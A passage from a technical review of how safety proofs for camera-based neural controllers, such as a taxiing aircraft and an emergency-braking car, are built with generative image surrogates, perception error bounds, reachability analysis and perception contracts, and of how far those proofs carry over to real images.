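The colour version also uses an easier perception network than Cai and colleagues' original, which contains an attention layer. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network, whose units compute weighted sums over small patches of the image. To measure the difference, they gave three networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting with the same 100 cells:

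| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Time per cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.17 m |

The network that was hardest to verify was also more than twice as accurate as the others. Choosing the convolutional network gives more proofs but worse distance estimates.

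Controllers that use attention can still be verified, at least partly. Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe for a 10 Hz controller with attention, which took 3,609 hours, compared with 374 hours for the convolutional version at the same rate.

### The scale reached so far

The most complete result for a whole manoeuvre is the grey braking system, with images of 32×32 pixels and two state variables. Researchers have analysed larger images and more variables, but only over short runs:

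| System | Image | Quantities that vary | Length of run | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, Akinwande and colleagues | 32×32, grey | 2 | until the car stops | 100% |
| Braking, Akinwande and colleagues | 32×32, colour | 2 | until the car stops | 82% |
| CartPole, Geng and colleagues | 96×96, grey | 4 | 0.4 s | 92% |
| Braking, Geng and colleagues | 96×96, grey | 4 | 2 s | 44% |

Geng and colleagues also use small starting sets. Their braking car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, a region about the size of four or five cells in the other braking grid. Estornell and colleagues' geometric bounds work for colour images of up to 100×100 pixels, but they are also limited to short runs.

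A 32×32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers. Boeing's TaxiNet takes 70 times as many, and a one-megapixel colour camera produces about a thousand times as many. More pixels make the generator and the perception network larger and usually loosen the bounds, though they don't add inputs to the joined network.

Extra state variables may be an even greater obstacle. If the car ahead could move, its speed would be a third variable, and a grid with 100 divisions per variable would have a million cells. At the grey version's average of about six minutes per cell, a single GPU would need 12 years. A fourth variable would raise this to about 1,200 years. Splitting the grid better can avoid much of this work, but Geng and colleagues' braking results show that verifying a system with four varying quantities is already difficult over two seconds.

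Checking a random sample of starting states avoids this growth. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) verifies 2,000 such states, each for all values of ten latent variables. The share that passes gives a lower bound on the probability that a new random start is safe in the surrogate system. If all 2,000 passed, this probability would be at least 97 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but the guarantee no longer covers every starting state. Each sample still needs a proof through the generator and the controller, and the paper's images were only 8×16 grey pixels.

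## What does a proof about generated images say about real ones?

The proofs for the taxiing aircraft and the braking car hold for every image the surrogate can generate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. A proof applies to the real world only if every real image, or at least the controller's reaction to it, is close enough to something the verifier has analysed.

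### The transfer condition

Let h(s, e) be the real image and g(s, z) a generated one, where z stands for latent variables within the range that the verifier analysed. Two assumptions are enough for a transfer:

1. For every state s, and for all environment conditions e in which the system is meant to work, some allowed z gives a generated image within a distance r of the real one.
2. The command changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, so L is a Lipschitz constant of the controller.

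The command for the real image then differs from the command for that generated image by at most L times r:

|C(h(s, e)) − C(g(s, z))| ≤ L r

The verifier can use this by widening each cell's command bounds by L r at both ends and recomputing the successors. Whenever the real state is in the computed set, the real command lies within the widened bounds, so the next real state is in the next computed set. If the dynamics model is correct and none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the real system is safe.

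*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) defines a "necessary subset" property that is close to the first assumption. A learned set of image changes has this property if it captures the real changes. The paper proves that one type of generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, has the property. But a model can only learn changes that appear in its data, so the theorem doesn't cover kinds of images that nobody collected.

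### Why L is usually too large

For the small taxiing network, the steering rule produces commands from −21.3 to 21.3 degrees over the grid of states. Two 128-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most √128 = 11.3 apart in Euclidean distance. A network that steers correctly at both extremes must therefore have a Lipschitz constant L of at least 42.7/11.3, or 3.8 degrees per unit of image distance.

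The distilled generator's typical pixel error of 0.041 corresponds to a distance of 0.46. Even if r were only 0.46, L r would be at least 1.7 degrees. In the cell worked by hand earlier, where commands lie between −9 and −7 degrees, the range of headings one second later would then widen from 2.5 degrees to about 6.

The true figures are probably worse, because the condition requires the largest distance over all real images, not a typical one, and L must hold for every pair of images, including noise patterns that no camera records. The papers on these surrogates report no value for L. The simplest bound on L is the product of each layer's largest amplification, which assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can.

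The product L r is also a worst case, in which the image errors line up with the pixels to which the controller is most sensitive. If each of n pixels is wrong by about δ, the bound on the command error is L δ √n. But independent pixel errors mostly cancel, and typically change the command by no more than about L δ. For such errors, the bound is therefore too large by a factor of about 11 for 128 pixels, 55 for a 32×32 colour image and 465 for Boeing's TaxiNet.

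For the braking car, the surrogate's error is large compared with the differences between frames that matter for braking. The released grey generator has a typical pixel error of 0.186. If a frame that calls for no braking and one that calls for full braking differ by that much, L r is at least the full range of the brake. The verifier must then allow for any braking command, so it can prove only what it could prove without a camera.

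A verifier could avoid L by adding the pixel error as an extra input and bounding the commands directly. Katz and colleagues suggest combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work. This would give tighter bounds but would bring back one input for every pixel.

### Distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues measured something close to r. For each training image, they used a network verifier to find the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Their recall is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of that nearest image. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image.

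The measure detected mode collapse, a serious fault in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts as real. One small generator, trained directly against the discriminator, produced only views of the gaps between the centre-line dashes, and its distances to the training images were clearly larger than those of the distilled generator. Mode collapse is particularly dangerous in verification because it can make a proof easier by leaving the verifier fewer images to consider.

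A generator with high recall can still miss some kinds of real images. If 1 per cent of real images show a puddle, a generator that can't draw puddles may have a recall of 99 per cent. Recall was also measured on the training images, so it depends on how well they represent what the camera will see. A real image with a slightly brighter runway may be as far from the nearest generated image as one with a displaced centre line, though only the displaced line should change the steering.

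The proof also depends on the range of the latent variables. During training, both ranged from −1 to 1. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues found that values near the edges often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range to ±0.8. Recall hardly changed, which supports the decision, but the cut removed 36 per cent of the latent space. The proof doesn't cover any realistic image that only the removed values could produce.

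Cai and colleagues hold all four braking latents within ±0.01, a much narrower range. If training drew them from a standard normal distribution, a common choice, all four would fall inside that range in only about four draws in a billion. The analysis that decided all 10,000 grey braking cells used the same generator and range, so it probably covers little more than one image for each distance. Cai and colleagues list wider ranges among the extensions that need more scalable methods.

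### Pixel error and structural similarity

Akinwande and colleagues compare surrogates with simulator images that their own models had not seen in training. They use two measures. Pixel error is the root mean square difference in brightness. Structural similarity compares the pattern within small windows, here 7×7 pixels. For two windows with mean brightness m₁ and m₂, standard deviations d₁ and d₂, and covariance k, it is:

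(2m₁m₂ + a)(2k + b) / ((m₁² + m₂² + a)(d₁² + d₂² + b))

The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and windows with unrelated patterns score close to 0.

| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Distilled adversarial generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
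| Braking, grey | Adversarial generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Adversarial generator | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

Akinwande and colleagues trained their own surrogates, called world models, by comparing generated images directly with simulator images instead of using a discriminator. The world models score better than the older generators on both measures in every scene. On the driving scenes, the older generators get the average brightness roughly right but don't reproduce the shapes accurately.

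The setup of the comparison partly favours the world models. The colour model received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the adversarial generators had their latent variables fixed at the centre of the range. The driving frames also came from the same set of simulated drives as the world model's training data. The training data for the older generators is unpublished, so part of their low score may come from a difference in scenery or camera settings.

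Both measures also use only one generated image per frame, so they can penalise a surrogate for having the right variation. In the earlier example, a dash makes a pixel white in a third of the images. A model that always predicts a grey of 0.33 for that pixel has a pixel error of 0.47. A generator that can draw both versions, but draws black at the centre of its latent range, has an error of 0.58. The grey model scores better, although recall would correctly favour the generator.

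Averages over the whole picture also give little weight to small objects. If a distant car covers 4 of 1,024 pixels and differs from the road by 0.5, leaving it out would raise the grey world model's pixel error only from 0.167 to 0.170, even though the car is the most important thing in the picture for emergency braking.

### Comparing the commands

A more direct test is to give the controller the real and generated images for the same state and compare the two commands. If the commands differed by at most c for every real image, the verifier could widen its bounds by c and would not need L or r.

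Katz and colleagues made a similar comparison by eye. The perception network's estimates had similar noise on real and generated images, and runs from nine starting positions looked alike. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also includes the difference in commands in the surrogate's training. On three simulated control tasks, this reduced a statistical bound on the distance between real and surrogate runs by 9 to 24 per cent.

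Agreement on commands can mislead in other ways. When the brake is already fully on, the controller may give the same command for a good image and a bad one. A small average difference may be a constant bias, which pushes the vehicle the same way at every step. The result also applies to only one controller, so engineers have to repeat the measurement, and perhaps retrain the surrogate, whenever they change the network.

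Researchers disagree about whether to use the controller's commands in training. Akinwande and colleagues fit their surrogate to the images alone, so it can serve several controllers, and good agreement on commands is independent evidence of fidelity. But if the aim is to verify one finished controller, it makes sense to train on its commands to reduce the errors that affect that controller. The commands must then agree on images not used in training.

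### How much variation should a surrogate have?

Geng and colleagues argue against using latent variables at all. Adversarial training uses them to produce varied images, whereas verification requires knowing which image belongs to each state. In their pendulum example, letting two latent variables vary by only ±0.1 spread the pendulum over pixels that should show background. They compare their surrogate with adversarial generators whose latent variables range over ±0.8. They took that range from earlier work, where it suited one particular runway generator, and there is no physical reason why it should suit a pendulum.

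A proof without latent variables covers one image per state. Abstract latent variables extend the proof to some further variation, but nobody can say which. If a latent variable is physical, such as the height of the sun in the colour braking system, we know which condition the proof covers, but it still doesn't apply to rain, fog or a different street. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested that system's surrogate on 13,056 frames from 240 drives in one simulated town.

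The surrogate uses the sun's height to rescale and shift each of eight internal feature maps, and then each colour channel. This works well for changes in overall brightness and colour. A shadow that lengthens as the sun sinks is harder to reproduce, because the surrogate has to fade between fixed patterns instead of moving the shadow's edge. A label such as "sun height" therefore identifies the intended condition but doesn't prove that the generated images match it.

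### Statistical bounds on the difference

No formal bound yet limits how far any of these surrogates can differ from a physical camera, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge for their own. The training and test images all come from simulators, so even a surrogate that matched its simulator perfectly might not match a real camera. Some researchers have instead estimated the difference between surrogate and camera statistically, but so far only with simulated cameras.

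In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) avoid generating images by training small networks that read the state directly and imitate the image-based controller. They verify the loop with these stand-ins, then run the original system and the stand-in from the same random starts and record the largest distance between the two runs for each start. From 60 distances per region, conformal prediction gives a bound that the distance for a new start from the same distribution exceeds with a probability of at most 5 per cent. Enlarging the reachable sets by this bound gives a statistical guarantee for the original controller.

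On a pendulum, the method verified 79 per cent of the cells found safe in simulation. The figure was 66 per cent using the sampled runs alone, without a proof. It was 41 per cent for a version that bounds the difference in commands, probably because the verifier then has to allow for the worst command error at every step.

The main theorem in *Bridging Dimensions* states that the enlarged set contains the original system's whole reachable set with 95 per cent probability, which is more than this calculation supports. The samples only show that the enlarged set contains the run from one random start with that probability, so runs from a small group of starting states could lie outside it. The 2025 paper on deterministic world models states the weaker, correct version.

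That paper applies the same idea to a surrogate that generates images. The table gives the 95 per cent bound on the distance between runs and the share of safe cells that the verifier could prove:

| | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, adversarial generator | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| Bound, surrogate without latent variables | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Safe cells proved for that surrogate | 85% | 96% | 93% |
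| Safe cells proved after adding the bound | 13% | 94% | 65% |

CartPole's limit is 12 degrees, and the bound of 0.093 adds 5.3 degrees to either side of the computed angle, which explains why so few cells still pass. The bound is looser than necessary because it sums the errors in all the state variables and then adds the whole sum to each one. With the adversarial generator, the bound would add 84 degrees and no cell could pass.

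In MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to climb a hill, a proof about images from the adversarial generator may have failed to carry over to the original images. Taken literally, the published scores mean that the verifier accepted every cell, although a third of the cells fail with the original images. Geng and colleagues say that it rejected every cell, but the scores don't fit that explanation.

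These guarantees require many runs of the original system. The pendulum study used 3,840 runs, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with an aircraft. The guarantees also hold only if new runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a change of season or airport could invalidate them.

### Do failures found in a surrogate recur on real robots?

A failure found in the surrogate system is easier to transfer to the real one than a proof is. Engineers can take a starting state from which the surrogate crashes and try it on the real system, without having to bound how much the two systems differ on all other images.

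Akinwande and colleagues say that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, citing *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026). That study instead tested whether a world model could detect failures in recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in data-centre cables while a technician steered it remotely.

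The model learned from normal runs to predict what the robot's gripper cameras and joint sensors would record next, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. High uncertainty triggered the alarm. The alarm flagged 95 per cent of nine failed runs and passed 88 per cent of seven normal ones, averaged over 32 ways of setting the threshold. Ward and colleagues did not search for failures inside the model and then try to reproduce them on the robot.

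The result is still relevant to surrogates. A similar alarm could warn when camera images differ from the images a proof is based on, although harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may also set it off. The error rates are very uncertain because they come from only 16 test runs.

Researchers could use the colour braking system to test directly whether failures found with generated images also occur with the simulator's own camera images. Each simulated collision comes with a distance, a speed and a series of sun heights, so they could repeat it with the camera images. Only about 190 of the 3,498 unsafe cells would be informative, because the others contain states from which no controller could stop in time. Akinwande and colleagues don't report such a test.

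## Can a bound on perception error replace the perception network in a proof?

A proof about the whole loop can rest on the single assumption that the perception network's estimate is always within a distance ε of the true state. The proof then doesn't have to describe images, the verifier needs neither a geometric sensor model nor a surrogate, and the size of the network no longer matters.

### A braking car with a 2-metre error

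A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 7.93) = 25.2 m to stop if it brakes at 7.93 m/s², like the braking car in earlier sections.

Now suppose that the estimated distance may be up to 2 m too long, and that the system decides every 0.05 s, as in Cai and colleagues' system. In the worst case, the estimate is just above the braking threshold when the true distance is 2 m shorter, and the car travels another 1 m before the next decision. The car must therefore brake when the estimated distance falls to 25.2 + 2 + 1 = 28.2 m.

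This calculation proves that the car stops in time from 20 m/s, provided the error bound holds for every image. To allow for the error, the car must brake earlier. If the estimate can also be 2 m too short, the car may start to brake at a true distance of 30.2 m and stop 5 m before the obstacle.

The same idea works for any loop with a separate state estimate. If K is the control rule that acts on the estimate, the loop becomes:

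next state = f(s, K(s + e)), with |e| ≤ ε

The error e replaces both the camera and the network. It may take any allowed value at each step, so the proof also covers errors that persist from image to image. For the taxiing aircraft, we can use a linear approximation near the centre line. Under this approximation, position errors of at most ε_p metres and heading errors of at most ε_θ degrees can push the aircraft up to about ε_p + 0.6 ε_θ metres off the line, however they vary over time. The factor 0.6 is the ratio of the two coefficients in the steering rule, 0.44/0.74.

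### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

A measured error bound usually holds only near the states where engineers collected images. But the vehicle stays near those states only if its estimates are good enough, so the argument seems circular. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, resolve this for linear systems by combining two inequalities:

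error ≤ R₀ + S × deviation

deviation ≤ d + G × error

Here the deviation is the distance from the true state to the nearest state in the training data. R₀ is the largest error on the training images, and S is an upper bound on how fast the error grows with the deviation. If every estimate were perfect, the deviation would be at most d. G is the controller's sensitivity, the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause over time.

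The first inequality holds only within a radius r of the training data. The theorem states that the vehicle never leaves this region if

G ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R₀/r)

Solving the two inequalities together then gives permanent limits:

deviation ≤ (d + G R₀) / (1 − S G)

error ≤ (R₀ + S d) / (1 − S G)

The paper prints the last numerator as R₀ + d, but the inequalities in its proof give R₀ + S d. The printed limit is too small if S is greater than 1.

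The taxiing aircraft has a G of about 1 for errors in position alone. Suppose that R₀ is 0.3 m, d is 0.5 m, r is 2 m and the error grows by at most 0.2 m per metre of deviation (S = 0.2). The condition allows a G of up to 2.1, so the theorem applies. The aircraft stays within 1 m of the training data and the error stays below 0.5 m. If S were 0.6, G would be at its limit and the aircraft could reach the edge of the region, and if S were any larger, the theorem would give no guarantee.

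The theorem assumes that the dynamics are linear and known, that each state produces one image, and that the error can't jump between nearby states. Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling many images around each training state and taking the steepest increase in error they find, plus a margin for the gaps between samples. Calculating that margin requires another smoothness constant, which the samples don't provide.

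Dean and colleagues show that the limit on G is necessary for some systems. They construct an error function with slope S that makes the loop unstable unless G is below 1/S. A controller that treats the estimates as ordinary sensor readings can therefore fail even if the errors are small near the training data.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 800×600-pixel dashboard images. The vehicle had to follow a repeating path under simplified dynamics, in which its two position coordinates move independently. One perception system was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched visual features against about 200 stored images. Across 200 runs, controllers designed with the limit on G kept the vehicle near the training data, while two standard designs let it drift away until perception failed. The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't test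 changes in light or weather.

### A safety margin in every command

A control barrier function is a way to enforce safety while the vehicle is moving. It is a function B of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Its rate of change has a part a(s) that comes from the vehicle's own motion and a part b(s)u that comes from the command u. The vehicle stays safe if every command satisfies

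a(s) + b(s)u + αB(s) ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. B may fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the edge, but must fall more slowly as the edge gets closer.

The controller can evaluate this condition only at the estimated state ŝ. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require a margin:

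a(ŝ) + b(ŝ)u + αB(ŝ) ≥ ε (L_a + L_B + L_b |u|)

L_a, L_B and L_b are Lipschitz constants of a, αB and b. If the true state is within ε of the estimate, the left side differs between the two states by at most the right side, so the original condition holds at the true state even though the controller has only the estimate.

Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 5 m from a wall and can set its approach speed u directly. Let B be the distance minus 5, and α be 0.5 per second. At 25 m, the original condition allows an approach speed of up to 10 m/s. With an error of up to 2 m, the margin is 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s, which reduces the limit to 9 m/s, as if the wall were 2 m closer.

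The last term, L_b |u|, matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. A strong command is then riskier because its effect is less certain. If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality. For each state, Dean and colleagues calculate the largest error at which a safe command still exists, which shows where the perception system needs more training images.

In operation, a program chooses the command closest to the normal controller's output, subject to the inequality. A more practical version allows small violations but penalizes them heavily. It always finds a command, but no longer strictly guarantees safety.

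Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that must keep its balance. A regression model trained on 800 images estimated the robot's position and pitch angle from the view of a fixed virtual camera. In the published example, the robot left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust one, which was designed for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in that run was 0.201, which slightly violated the theorem's assumption. The Lipschitz constants were estimated from differences between grid points, so they could also be too low.

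### One calculation for the whole loop

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies a finished controller instead of adding a margin to its commands. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, combines the camera, estimator, controller and dynamics into one system whose only unknown inputs are the perception error and any disturbance to the motion. In practice, it also models perception as the true state plus a bounded error.

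Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns a value V to each state and time: the smallest safety margin during the rest of the run if the errors are as harmful as possible. On the runway, the margin is the distance to the edge. If V is zero or less, some allowed sequence of errors leads to a failure. The solver computes V as follows:

1. At the end of the run, it sets V to the current safety margin in each state on a grid.
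2. It moves back by a small time step and finds the allowed error that lowers V fastest in each state.
3. It updates V, using the current margin wherever that is lower, and repeats the process until it reaches the start.

For a simple control rule, the solver can find the worst error with a formula. For a neural controller, it uses bounds on the controller's commands that a network verifier computes, which can make the result more conservative. The grid also introduces numerical errors, which a strict proof would have to bound.

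Lin and colleagues applied this to the taxiing aircraft with the proportional steering rule used in earlier sections. They measured perception errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds that covered different shares of those errors. They could prove that the aircraft, from a perfect start on the centre line, stays on the runway for 20 seconds only if the bounds covered at most 99.68 per cent of the observed errors.

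The remaining 0.32 per cent is about one error in 310. With one image a second and independent errors, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one. The proof doesn't cover those runs, although one bad estimate would rarely push the aircraft off the runway. The linear estimate above suggests that the proof fails only at very large bounds, for example 4 m and 10 degrees together.

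Some sequence of errors within the limits drives the model off the runway. Loose bounds on the commands don't cause this failure, because the control rule is simple enough for an exact search. But the analysis allows the largest error in every state and at every moment, which the real network may never produce.

Changing the controller can help. At 99.7 per cent coverage, the original steering rule was unsafe, but Lin and colleagues found safe alternatives. A rule that responds too strongly to position overcorrects when the position estimate is wrong. One that responds too strongly to heading can let the aircraft drift sideways while it is on course according to its estimates.

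The second case study is a rover that drives at 1 m/s among obstacles in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Both errors return to zero when the rover turns on its headlights. RoVer-CoRe calculates how long the lights can safely stay off in each state. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, with random errors, and these missed many of the unsafe states. The error growth rates and the reset to zero are assumptions of the model.

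They also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a tool that follows sets of states through the network and the dynamics. Both analysed the same small neural controller with one obstacle and the same error bounds. The table gives the size of the set of starting states that each tool could not prove safe, in m²·rad:

| Length of run | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
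| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

NNV's excess grows because it encloses the states in a box after every step. RoVer-CoRe was also faster, taking about 27 seconds on a GPU compared with 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. Its weakness is that the number of grid points again multiplies with every extra state variable.

### One bound for every state

A uniform bound has to be as large as the worst error anywhere. Distance estimates are often worse for distant objects, so suppose that the error is at most 10 per cent of the true distance. Over a range of 60 m, the uniform bound is then 6 m. For the braking car, the two bounds give these thresholds:

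| Speed | Stopping distance | Braking threshold with 6 m bound | Braking threshold with 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 25.2 m | 32.2 m | 28.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 12.8 m | 7.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.3 m | 6.4 m | 0.4 m |

With the uniform bound, a proof would fail for a controller that lets the car creep up to a stopped vehicle in a queue, even if the perception network's estimates at short range were excellent.

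*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) is an early paper that exploits this difference. Its emergency brake stays off until the estimated distance falls to 16.5 m, then brakes just hard enough to stop at the obstacle. The method searches for failures in simulation and uses them to adjust the error model and the threshold. Waiting for reliable estimates avoids needless early braking, which could cause a rear-end collision. But it also limits the car's speed, because brakes that decelerate it at 7.93 m/s² can stop it within 16.5 m only from about 16 m/s or less.

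Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the states into regions and bound the perception error separately in each. For each of many runs, they record the largest error in each region. Conformal prediction turns these maxima into bounds, as it did earlier for the distance between surrogate and original runs. The verifier then uses whichever bound applies to the states it has reached. The guarantee is again statistical because the bounds come from conformal prediction.

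More regions allow a closer fit, but each bound must then hold with greater confidence. For example, an overall failure probability of 5 per cent leaves 1 per cent for each of five regions. Waite and colleagues therefore search for boundaries that keep the bounds small in frequently visited states. One version gives extra weight to the start of a run, because early uncertainty has more time to grow. On a simulated car climbing a hill, their method produced significantly smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary over time.

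*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* extends the method to regions in two dimensions and to the small racing car with lidar. In this extension, a reachable set that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches with different error bounds, and the number of branches can grow quickly. The verifier merges branches that overlap, which saves time but makes the result less precise.

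Perception error can also vary with environment conditions, which dividing up the states doesn't separate. If the error is 2 m by day but 15 m at dusk, a bound covering both must be 15 m, and the car at 20 m/s must brake when its estimated distance is 41.2 m instead of 28.2 m. Using the smaller bound by day requires a reliable way to tell which condition applies.

### Where the bound comes from

The proofs in this section take ε as given. Engineers can derive it from a sensor model, as Santa Cruz and colleagues did for the road sign, but the bound then depends on that model. Otherwise they have to measure it, and a low average error doesn't establish a bound.

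*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) demonstrates this with an unstable system whose estimate is perfect everywhere in its operating range except one point, where it reads zero. A random test would almost certainly miss that point and find no error. But a suitable sequence of target positions takes the system there, and the wrong estimate then lets it reach the edge of the range, beyond which perception fails and the state grows without limit.

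Ruling out such points requires dense samples and an assumption about how smoothly the estimate varies between them. Dean and Recht prove an error bound over a whole region for a simple estimator that averages the known positions of similar training images. But the data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving their bound on the resulting loss of control performance takes about 64 times as much data for two variables and about 1,000 times as much for six.

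The theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same image, so it doesn't cover changes in weather or light. If a wet runway pushes the error above ε, the vehicle can leave the computed reachable set, and the proof no longer covers the rest of the run even if later estimates are accurate.

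## What is a perception contract, and how is one built and checked?

A uniform error bound has to hold in every state, even where the vehicle could tolerate much larger errors. A perception contract replaces the bound with a relation M between the true state s and the estimate ŝ, so it can allow different errors in different states. M(s) is the set of estimates that the contract allows when the true state is s. A contract has to meet two conditions:

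- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe even if the estimate in each state s can be anything in M(s).
- **Conformance:** the real camera and perception network always produce an estimate in M(s), throughout the operational design domain (the environment conditions in which the system is meant to work).

Together, these conditions imply that the real system is safe, because the true state stays inside the computed reachable set at every step, as it does with the widened command bounds for surrogates.

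Correctness involves only the dynamics, the controller and a few state variables, so existing tools can often prove it. But Mitra and colleagues point out that a network verifier can't check conformance, because it relates the network's output to the input image, while the contract relates the output to the true state behind the image. Engineers can only test conformance on images for which they know the true state.

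### How much error a lane can tolerate

Suppose the centre of a car must stay within 1 m of the middle of the lane, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half its estimated offset. If the true offset is y and the estimate is ŷ, the next offset is y − ŷ/2. The car stays within 1 m if ŷ is between 2(y − 1) and 2(y + 1). A stricter rule would be that the car may never move further from the middle. The two rules allow these estimates:

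| True offset | Staying within 1 m | Never moving further out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 m | exactly 0 m |
| 0.5 m | −1 to 3 m | 0 to 2 m |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 m | 0 to 4 m |

Under the first rule, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 m in either direction when the car is in the middle. At an offset of 1 m, it can be up to 3 m too high but only 1 m too low, because a negative estimate would steer the car out of the lane. A uniform bound would have to be 1 m. A network whose error reaches 1.5 m in the middle and falls steadily to 0.5 m at the edge would break that bound but conform to the contract.

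The stricter rule also keeps the car in its lane, but it allows no error in the middle. The size of M(s) therefore depends on both the vehicle and the safety argument the engineers choose.

### A centre from data and a radius from safety

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues developed an early way to build such a relation in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), and Hsieh, Li and colleagues published a revised version as *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). Their main example is a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a widely used lane detector that takes colour images of 512×256 pixels. The car starts within 1.2 m of the lane's centre and within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and must stay within 2 m of the centre.

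The method divides these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. It then builds and checks the contract as follows:

1. In each cell, it fits a linear function that predicts the network's estimate from the true offset and heading. The prediction is the centre of the allowed set, which accounts for systematic errors such as a constant bias to the left.
2. An optimisation program finds the closest estimate to this centre that would break the safety rule at the next step, from any state in the cell. The radius of the allowed set is just below that distance.
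3. A program verifier called CBMC checks the controller's C code together with the motion model. In place of the perception network, it uses a function that can return any allowed estimate.

The last step also covers differences between the formulas and the code, such as where the code avoids a division by zero. Computing the sets took about 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

The contract is correct by construction because the radius comes from the safety rule. The data determine only the centre, so nothing ensures that the network's estimates fall within the radius. Hsieh and colleagues measured the share that do, using at least 300 images per cell from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The share was above 90 per cent in several of the smallest cells but close to zero near the middle of the lane.

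The low share comes from their safety rule that a combined measure of offset and heading error must never grow. Like the stricter rule in the table, it allows almost no estimation error in the middle of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues consider nonconforming estimates there unimportant because the car is safest in the middle. But a good lane-keeping system spends most of its time there, and when its estimates don't conform, the proof doesn't limit where the car goes next.

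Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, fix this by relaxing the rule so that the car has to move towards the middle only when it is far enough away. In the lane example, letting the car drift up to 0.2 m from the middle would allow estimates between −0.4 and 0.4 m there.

### Searching for a formula

Astorga and colleagues also replace the circular sets with logical formulas, which can describe more complicated shapes. One program builds a decision tree that allows every pair of true and estimated states in the training data. A second program searches for an allowed pair that would break the safety rule. If it finds one, the first program must build a new tree that excludes that pair. The search can succeed only if no estimate in the training data breaks the rule.

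For one region of states, the search produced the following contract, where y and θ are the true offset and heading and d and ψ are the estimates:

- If y + θ + d + ψ is at least 0.163, then y + θ − ψ must be at least 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ must be below 0.415.
- Otherwise, θ + ψ must be below 0.132.

A computer can check this instantly for any labelled image, but as Astorga and colleagues note, a person could hardly have written it.

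Such a check can reveal a fault on a test drive where nothing went wrong, as long as other sensors record the true state. For example, a bad estimate may be harmless on a dry road at low speed but break a contract that also covers higher speeds and wet roads.

### Removing conditions until the proof works

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, reverse the order. They choose the size of the allowed sets to fit the data, then look for environment conditions in which the resulting contract is correct. Their algorithm has four steps:

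1. It samples states and conditions, runs the perception system on them, and fits a centre and a radius that both vary with the state. The radius is large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates.
2. It computes the reachable set under this contract. If the set stays within the safe region, the algorithm returns the contract and the conditions it covers.
3. If the set lies completely outside the safe region at some time, the algorithm reports those starting states and conditions as a failure.
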